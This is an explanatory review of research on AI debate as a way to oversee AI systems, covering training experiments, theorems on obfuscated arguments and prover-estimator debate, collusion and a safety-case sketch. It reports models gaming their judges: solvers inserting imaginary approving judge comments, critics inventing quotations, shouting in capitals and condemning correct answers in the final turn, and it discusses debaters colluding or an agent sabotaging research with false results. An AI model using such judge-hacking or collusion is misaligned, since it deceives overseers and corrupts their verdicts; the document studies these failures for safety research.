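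The same model played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role. A judge decided whether the final answer was correct. It saw the solution and the critique, but not the private reasoning behind them. The solver and the critic split the judge's eight votes as their rewards. For each problem, the system picked either the solution or the critique at random, generated several versions of it and compared their rewards, so about half of the training went into solving and half into criticising.

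After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible, whatever its merits. The earlier training experiments on QuALITY instead aimed to make the judge more accurate.

The researchers used the correct answers as rewards only in a comparison run, which indicates roughly how well the solver could do with a perfect judge.

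| Source of the reward | Solver's peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, closing about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers.

### What the solver learned

The difference was larger after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. This matters more than the 2.1-point difference at the peak, because on a task without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

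The solver without a critic learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of the published transcripts concerns a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem is to find how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Any of the first seven letters could still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The solver answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or the boss may deliver it at any point while the secretary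 works through the pile. With k letters left, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all 128 combinations gives 704.

After its argument, the solver added a passage in which an imaginary critic finds no flaws and an imaginary judge finds the logic clean. It called the result an "easy win". The real judge repeated the solver's steps and accepted the answer.

With a critic, the judge had a specific claim to check. In another problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of a product. It answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that the problem's conditions rule out the point the solver used, because an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one real solution there. The judge tried at length to find the minimum itself and failed, but it confirmed the critic's claim and rejected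 the answer.

Tricks that fool the judge also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained solvers on a fifth of the problems, the solver that learned from correct answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. The solver that learned from the judge showed a smaller gap in reward between practised and new problems. A likely reason is that the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas a mathematical method may suit only a few. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

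### How strong the result is

The averages come from three training runs without a critic, four with one, and only one with correct answers, so the 45% figure is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that training with a critic reaches the higher peak. They acknowledge that this probability is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

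The runs also differed in learning speed. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A slower solver would take longer to discover tricks, and the paper reports no run without a critic at the lower rate. Slower learning could therefore account for part of the delay in judge hacking, though it explains the higher peak less easily.

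Some evidence suggests that the solvers and critics had stopped changing much, at least in how often they won. The researchers set solvers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier or later stages. Later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same solver until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently. The win rate between a solver and critic from the same stage could not show this, because it can stay level while both improve.

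Two simpler remedies without a critic failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the one it rated higher, on the theory that a correct solution would expose a false one. The solver hacked this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge's choices depended partly on things other than correctness. In the other, the solver had to write in short numbered steps. The solver's accuracy peaked lower and fell faster, perhaps because following the format took effort.

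### What the critic learned

The researchers usually told the critic to be an honest broker, to confirm correct solutions, and never to mislead the judge. In another version, they told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. In both cases, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which often worked, and to quibble about the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of votes.

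The scoring rule explains why the instructions had so little effect. Confirming a correct solution usually earns the critic nothing, while a quibble that wins a single vote earns 0.125. Over thousands of attempts, quibbling therefore becomes more common regardless of the instructions.

The same thing happened when Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give convincing wrong answers. It obeyed at first, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. By the end of training it was solving problems normally, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver with ordinary instructions. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than defending an error. This result is encouraging, but the researchers call the test relatively mild, and an instruction is much easier to train away than a habit of deception a model has already learned.

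Length was a bigger problem. The judge favoured long texts, so in preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, since a solver gains little by being right if the critic wins regardless of the answer.

Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. At 150 words the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default. A limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. On a task without an answer key, developers would notice a critic that won nearly every time, but would find it harder to tell whether the limit was too strict.

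The critic was apparently better at assessing solutions than at persuading the judge. In a separate test, the researchers kept the solver fixed and trained the critic on correct answers. It learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well when they rewarded it for that, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have changed its initial verdict too rarely.

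*RLAC* (2025) has the critic name one requirement that the output probably fails to meet, and an external validator checks whether the output meets it. For a biography, the critic might name a fact that looks wrong. The validator's finding is used to train both the writer and the critic. The writer learns to satisfy even the requirements it is most likely to miss, and the critic gains nothing from a persuasive complaint if the validator finds that the output meets the requirement. But the method needs a validator that can check each requirement reliably, and none exists for many of the tasks that worry Kenton and colleagues.

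### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then no longer solve most of the problems itself, so it had to rely on what the players wrote.

Critics exploited this by inventing quotations from the solution, falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and writing in capital letters. The judge often believed them. Their valid points were mostly about copying mistakes. Even so, the judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic than without one.

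Letting the solver reply to the critique helped further. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with a critic and the normal judge. However, the solver also learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations of its own in its rebuttals. Rebuttals had shown no benefit in preliminary experiments with the normal judge, and Elasky and colleagues had found little benefit from them when grading finished answers.

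A rebuttal may therefore be useful mainly when a judge cannot check a critic's claims without help. For example, if the critic invents a quotation, the solver can point out that it never wrote those words. However, adding a third turn also reduced the share of training spent on the first solution from a half to a third, so slower learning could again explain part of the improvement.

In the most extreme version, the researchers told both the solver and the critic to mislead the weak judge. The critic invented errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts were less reliable than with ordinary instructions, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same.

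### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between the solver's accuracy and the judge's. They trained Qwen3-30B on the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the longer version of their debate, the solver proposed an answer, the critic objected, the solver replied and the critic spoke last.

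The solver's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, its final accuracy was higher with a critic than without one, though not as high as with training on correct answers. But after about 50 training steps in the longer version, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It would agree with the solver in its first speech, then call the solution incorrect in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

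A solver can keep improving even when a critic's attacks make the judge less accurate, as long as the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these rates to 30% and 5%. If 70% of answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 78% to about 50%. But the judge is still 25 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, so training still favors right answers. If the critic got every answer rejected, training would no longer favor right answers.

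This makes the judge's accuracy an imperfect measure of whether training works. Accuracy still matters if developers want to use the verdicts themselves or to know whether a trained model's high scores mean anything.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and their own mainly to task difficulty. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions, so it had little left to learn. They think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini model had harder problems and more room to improve, both as a solver and as a critic.

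That is plausible, because a critic with little left to learn about finding errors can raise its reward mainly through rhetoric. But the critics also had different length limits. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, a critique could run to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words, and the critic in the longer debate spoke twice. The Gemini critics were limited to 150 words, and without a limit they too had overwhelmed the judge. Nobody has varied difficulty and length separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

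The two experiments also differ in how much evidence they provide. Wells and colleagues reported a single random seed and had spent more time improving the debate prompts than the solver-only prompts. When they also used Qwen3-30B as the judge, training with a critic no longer had a clear advantage. That judge was almost perfect at the start, so a critic could add little, but the judge too began to reject more correct solutions as training went on.

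Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the solver can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Simultaneous statements would remove the advantage of the last word, but the critic could still exaggerate, and a judge that rewards harsh language would probably still reward the exaggeration.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

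Training runs are expensive, and their failures are hard to interpret because they may come from the debate or from a badly chosen training setting. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, selected among sampled outputs instead of training the model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals of each critique. This cost about $500 per question, and the main experiments used only 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs, all chosen to be hard for the model.

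A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate with a single word, and its probability of answering "yes" served as the score. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver drew n solutions at random from the 50 and submitted the one with the highest score. The solution ranked k-th from the bottom is selected with probability

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen. With n = 10, the highest-scoring solution has an 18% chance, and the top five together have 65%. Raising n therefore simulates stronger training. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, makes the critic favour critiques that lower the solver's score. This lets researchers vary the pressure on the solver and the critic separately, which is difficult in real training.

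Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming questions, even as the judge became more convinced. Adding a critic reversed the decline on programming and also improved accuracy on the proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Extra thinking tokens for the solver did not explain the gains on programming and puzzles, but on the proofs they helped more than debate did.

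Selecting the strongest critiques, however, made almost no difference. A critic that was only told to attack did about as well as one optimised to win. This appears to conflict with preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, in which fixed critics were no better than no critic. They concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver.

Both results could be correct. Choosing among 50 solutions can only find tricks that the model already uses fairly often, and a fixed critic may be enough to counter those. In a long training run, the solver can develop new tricks and learn which ones get past a fixed critic on every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect tricks that generalise in this way. The method's estimates also become noisier as selection gets stronger, so it could have missed a small benefit.

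In one programming example, a stronger critique led the judge to reject an incorrect program, even though the critique itself contained an error. The program was meant to calculate how many random steps, on average, it takes to visit every point on a star-shaped network, but it used a wrong formula. For the smallest star, which has two arms, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique gave the correct value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct value is 5, since the first end takes one step to reach and the other takes four more on average, so the stronger critique had identified a real counterexample but miscalculated it.

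A follow-up analysis, posted as a comment on the article, compared two ways to use extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved the solver's accuracy a lot. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having the judge score each solution several times, which makes the average score less erratic, rather than from having a skilled opponent.

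### An opponent as a brake

An image experiment from August 2026 gives similar evidence. It reused the pixel game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, with better comparisons. The researchers divided each image into 36 squares, and the judge, a small classifier, saw only four of them. In the one-player version, the player named what the image showed and chose all four squares. In the debate version, an opponent chose two of the four to undermine the player's claim.

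The researchers varied how hard the players searched for squares that would sway the judge. At the lowest setting, the players revealed squares at random. At settings in between, they picked at random from their best few moves, and at the highest, they always made the best possible move. The judge had learned from random squares and did not adapt to the players.

As a lone player searched harder, its accuracy at naming images fell on all six image sets, by 3 to 23 percentage points. It was finding rare combinations of squares that made the judge confident in a wrong answer. With an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly level, ending between 4 points below and 2 points above where it started.

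That starting point was already a good method because it amounts to an ensemble of the judge's opinions. When the squares are random, the player does best by naming whatever the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 possible combinations of four squares. When both players searched equally hard, debate beat the ensemble by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets. The opponent mostly stopped the player from exploiting the judge and added little information of its own.

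In a second version, the judge was trained on the games, so it could adapt to the players' tactics. Debate then had no meaningful advantage. On handwritten digits, for example, when the judge could see the player's claim, accuracy was 94.4% with a lone player and 94.1% with the best form of debate. If the benefit came from the opponent's ability to expose lies, a judge trained on the games should have gained at least as much from debate.

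The result may not carry over to language. An ensemble would be much less useful with text, because four random lines from a book will rarely answer a question about it, whereas four random squares of a picture give some information about the picture. The players also made no arguments, whereas in the mathematics experiments a critic could do some of the judge's reasoning for it, as when it identified the impossible minimum.

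The critic in those experiments may have worked partly by restraining the solver. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working better than other restraints as models improve, because a stronger model also makes a stronger critic. They mention limiting how far training can change the model and updating the source of reward during training, but tested neither. A direct comparison would give one solver a critic and another a limit on how far it may drift from the original model, with the same learning rate and amount of computation. If the solver with a critic reached a higher peak, the critic would be contributing more than restraint.

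## Arguments too long to check, and what theory can guarantee

In the mathematics training experiments, the judge could read the whole solution, but people could not do that for every research project or large codebase an AI system produces. The main reason to think debate might still work comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

### One path through a tree of claims

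In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of a quick computation. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies solutions for it to check, it can solve those in NP. With two opponents who play perfectly over many turns, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

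The judge manages this by following a single path through a tree of claims. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob, the critic, points to a false count, and Alice must split that range in the same way.

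| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge only has to add small numbers and, at the end, notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, 100 splits would replace about 10³⁰ separate checks. If every count Alice gives is true, Bob has no false count to point to.

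Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. The weak point is that Bob has to know which half is wrong at every split, which for very large numbers means counting the primes himself. The theorem avoids this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. One step is wrong, but neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. Bob has other evidence that the claim is false, but the judge checks only the one step he picks. On average, he exposes the error in one of every 1,000 debates and Alice wins the rest, so training on these verdicts would teach a model to make such arguments. Letting the judge check 100 steps would raise Bob's chance only to 10%.

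Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They had people debate physics problems before judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

The researchers had already found ways to counter several other dishonest tactics. In one, a debater could make a vague statement and later give it whatever meaning was convenient. They countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot adjust its answer accordingly. Human debaters cannot be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

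They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are easy to construct. To defend a false claim, a debater picks a related statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then argues for both "A" and "if A, then my claim". In formal logic, exactly one of these is false, but an opponent who can't tell whether A is true doesn't know which one. The debater then splits both statements in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false.

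Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile as dishonest ones, so rejecting every long argument would not solve the problem. In two honest arguments from the physics debates, less than half of the tree contained about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any claim at the end of a branch was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

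Barnes and Christiano gave examples of the problem but did not measure how often it would defeat an honest debater. Their explanation suggests that it could be common, because an expert may know an answer from experience while the step-by-step argument that a layperson could follow is long and unfamiliar even to the expert. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it, either because the argument is small enough or because it fails only when many steps are wrong.

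### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require Alice to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. She can no longer hide an error inside a broad claim such as "this number has no factors in this range", because she would have to write out every division. Bob checks every step and points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, even if the argument has 1,000 of them. The honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

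Human judgement is less predictable than arithmetic, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

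Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion must change by at most K points. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps (about 32 for 1,000 steps).

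For a fixed K, the number of human judgements does not depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 would require millions of judgements of the disputed step. A version that the researchers checked with the proof software Lean uses different constants, and the designers of a practical system would presumably accept a weaker guarantee.

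The protocol also requires the debaters to predict human judgements accurately at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some kinds of question. The most restrictive requirement is writing out all the reasoning in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. For a large program, Alice would have to explain in advance how and why every piece of code works.

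### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid this cost. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
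2. Alice splits the claim into a few smaller claims that would together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. Alice picks one smaller claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. After the last split, the judge decides the remaining question.

In each round, the scoring rule compares the probability Bob earlier gave a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction correctly and loses it otherwise, and Bob's score is always the negative of hers. In the last round, a human verdict replaces Bob's estimates. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice can recover what she loses while Bob tells a consistent lie.

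This changes the result of the 1,000-step argument. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose Alice presents all 1,000 steps at once. Bob says that exactly one is wrong and that each is 99.9% likely to be right. If Alice picks a step and says his probability is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. Her average gain is zero, so Bob avoids losing without finding the flaw.

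The theorem extends this to any dishonest strategy. For each one, there is a Bob who can give probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth, using only a limited multiple of her computing power. The multiple rises steeply with the number of parts, because Bob has to consider every combination. One factor in the formula is q × 2³ᑫ for q parts, which is 128 for two parts and more than 10 billion for ten. Alice would therefore have to split a 1,000-step argument into a few parts at a time.

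The proof also does not show how to train Bob. It constructs his probabilities by repeatedly correcting them against the right answers, which nobody has when debate is needed. It shows that a good strategy exists and is not too complex, but training would have to find it by other means.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The same 1,000 steps cause trouble for an honest Alice. Suppose every step is right, but Bob falsely says one is wrong and again rates each step at 99.9%. Alice correctly says his probability is too low, but she gains only 0.001, so Bob is barely penalized for lying about the whole argument.

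Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. When ρ is low, small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| A majority of studies decides, and two-thirds support the claim | 4 |
| A majority of 99 papers decides, and 50 support the claim | 50 |
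| All 1,000 steps must hold | 1,000 |

In the first example, overturning the majority would take errors in one-sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those that support the claim. If the claim is false, a supporting study picked at random has at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong. In the second example, one bad paper among 50 is enough to overturn the conclusion.

The stability requirement excludes most long mathematical proofs and any other argument in which every step is essential, so the protocol will reject such arguments even when they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, and they suggest checking mathematical parts with software such as Lean and using debate for the rest. Many of the honest arguments in the physics debates also depended on every part, so prover-estimator debate probably would not have helped them.

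An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three researchers who joined the project found and fixed. The corrected paper, dated July 2026, redefines stability to limit changes in the probability of each part on its own, instead of its probability given the other parts.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice splits the claim into parts and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ from the structure of the argument, and Alice loses if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that part until the judge can decide. Bob does not need to know which parts are false.

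If Alice's claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part in each round. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, he has at least a 1/64 chance of catching her in each debate, so about 190 repetitions would expose her with 95% probability. Checking the whole tree would take 970,299 judgements if every claim had 99 parts. Honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average across questions and requires Bob to have adapted to Alice's strategy.

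Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgement is asking questions and reading the answers. For an argument with 1,000 separate steps, all essential, their formula implies that an honest critic and the judge would together need to check at least 900 steps to be right 95% of the time. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this limit because Bob does nearly all of the checking.

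Li and colleagues conclude that further progress needs different assumptions about human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explores one possibility, in which a single AI system proves its result to the judge without an opponent. According to Li and colleagues, this method requires either a computation that tolerates some wrong judgements or judgements that follow a particular algebraic pattern. It also requires a full plan of the computation at the start, whereas debaters can split a claim as they go.

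### How much the judge has to read

Even if Bob can find every error, the judge has limited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. In the paper's main method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step of a computation, and Bob gives the position of one that is wrong. The judge reads the position, Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on. For a computation of m steps, this takes log₂ m + 3 bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 steps.

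For any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The paper's conclusion gives around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, regardless of how complex the problem is, but this is closer to a minimum than a general estimate. By the formula above, a computation of a million steps needs 23 bits and one of a trillion steps needs 43. Letting the judge choose bits at random would hardly reduce the number.

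Forty-three bits is still very few, although a person would need more context to understand a disputed sentence than a computer needs to check one operation. The larger gap between theory and practice is that the debaters again have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error. The result suggests that Bob's search for the error is a bigger obstacle than the judge's reading time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the figures would stay as low with less powerful debaters or with real language models.

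### Training models on prover-estimator debate

These theorems show which strategies would succeed, but not whether models can learn them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate using questions about the long texts in QuALITY. Alice and Bob began as copies of the same small Llama model, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. More capable models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated Bob after every batch of debates, training his probabilities to match those models' verdicts, and updated Alice after every fifth batch.

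Neither side learned much. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's behaviour hardly changed. Alice's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better. In a debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's smaller claims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed close to 50%, even though Bob could see the story.

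Guan and Hou compared these results with the theory's assumptions and found that none of them held. The theory requires a Bob with accurate probabilities, stable ways of splitting a claim, debaters who learn to respond well to each other, and a reliable judge. The stand-in judge's verdicts were also noisy, partly because the claims it assessed were poorly constructed.

They conclude that the failure is structural, not just a result of small models, but the experiment does not establish this. They list model size, shallow debates and limited computing power among its limitations; training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days. They also never tested arguments with a deliberately hidden flaw. The abstract describes models that exploit Bob's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that Alice barely changed.

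The experiment does show that models need some basic skills before the incentives can work. Rewarding Alice for choosing the right smaller claim achieves little if none of the claims are relevant. Guan and Hou suggest training Bob separately first and restricting the kinds of claim Alice can make. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a much stronger model did learn from an opponent, but the critic only had to comment on a finished solution.

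### When opposition adds no information

A model from October 2025 asks what competition guarantees when the judge simply adds up the evidence. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, describe a judge who starts with some belief about a yes-or-no question and adjusts it after a message from each side:

Λ = Λ₀ + l_A + l_B.

Here Λ₀ is the judge's initial log-odds, or logit, for "yes". The other two terms are the weight of evidence in each message. A judge who starts at 50% has log-odds of 0. If Alice's message adds 2 and Bob's subtracts 1, the total is 1, or a probability of 73%.

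The model limits how much each message can contribute. With a limit of 2, one message can change the odds by a factor of at most 7.4. A judge who was 90% sure could fall to 55% after one opposing message, but no further.

Even with this limit, competition is not guaranteed to improve the judge's decisions. Each side wants to win, so both might make equally forceful cases regardless of which answer is right. A sensible judge would then ignore them and make as many errors as without a debate, and neither side could gain by changing its approach. This is a worst case, and Chen and colleagues accept that other debates can be informative. Unlike their ideal judge, real judges can also do worse with a debate than when deciding alone.

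They then argue that debaters should collaborate, but their mathematical comparison is uneven because it compares the worst stable outcome of competitive debate with the best stable outcome of collaborative debate. It also assumes that collaborating debaters want to give the judge as much information about the truth as possible, which is the behaviour developers are trying to produce.

Their experiments offer some separate support. Six pairs of models looked for errors in AI-written responses. In four pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model working alone, and debaters often invented evidence or sounded too certain. Collaborative debate was the only version that beat the better model on average. The F2 measure used for scoring gives more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms. If 60% of responses contained an error, a judge who flagged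 every response would score 0.88 out of 1. Some of the difference in scores could therefore reflect how readily the judge reported errors under each protocol.

### Collusion and the safety case

A debate also fails if the two sides cooperate against the judge. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so Bob could let any error through by staying silent.

Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that debaters gain nothing overall from cooperating, even over many debates, because the game is zero-sum. If two models took turns letting each other win, each would win half the time, and either could do better by breaking the arrangement. But this assumes that winning is each model's only goal. Two copies of a model that shared the goal of getting a flawed program passed would have a reason to cooperate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a related open problem,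 that debaters could hide information in the smaller claims. None of these papers tests whether models collude.

A developer who relied on debate would have to deal with all of these problems together. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the argument such a developer might make. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that this makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors.

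Guan and Hou's experiment shows how hard it can be to establish that an agent debates well. The theorems mainly support the link between debating well and being honest, but only for arguments that meet the theorems' conditions and judges whose own answers are reliable. They offer little assurance that the agent stays honest after training, so Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training it while it is in use.

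Prover-estimator debate promises correct answers only on most questions, which limits where a company could use such an agent. Some errors may be acceptable in research where later experiments would expose a false result, but not in a decision where a single wrong answer could cause irreversible harm.
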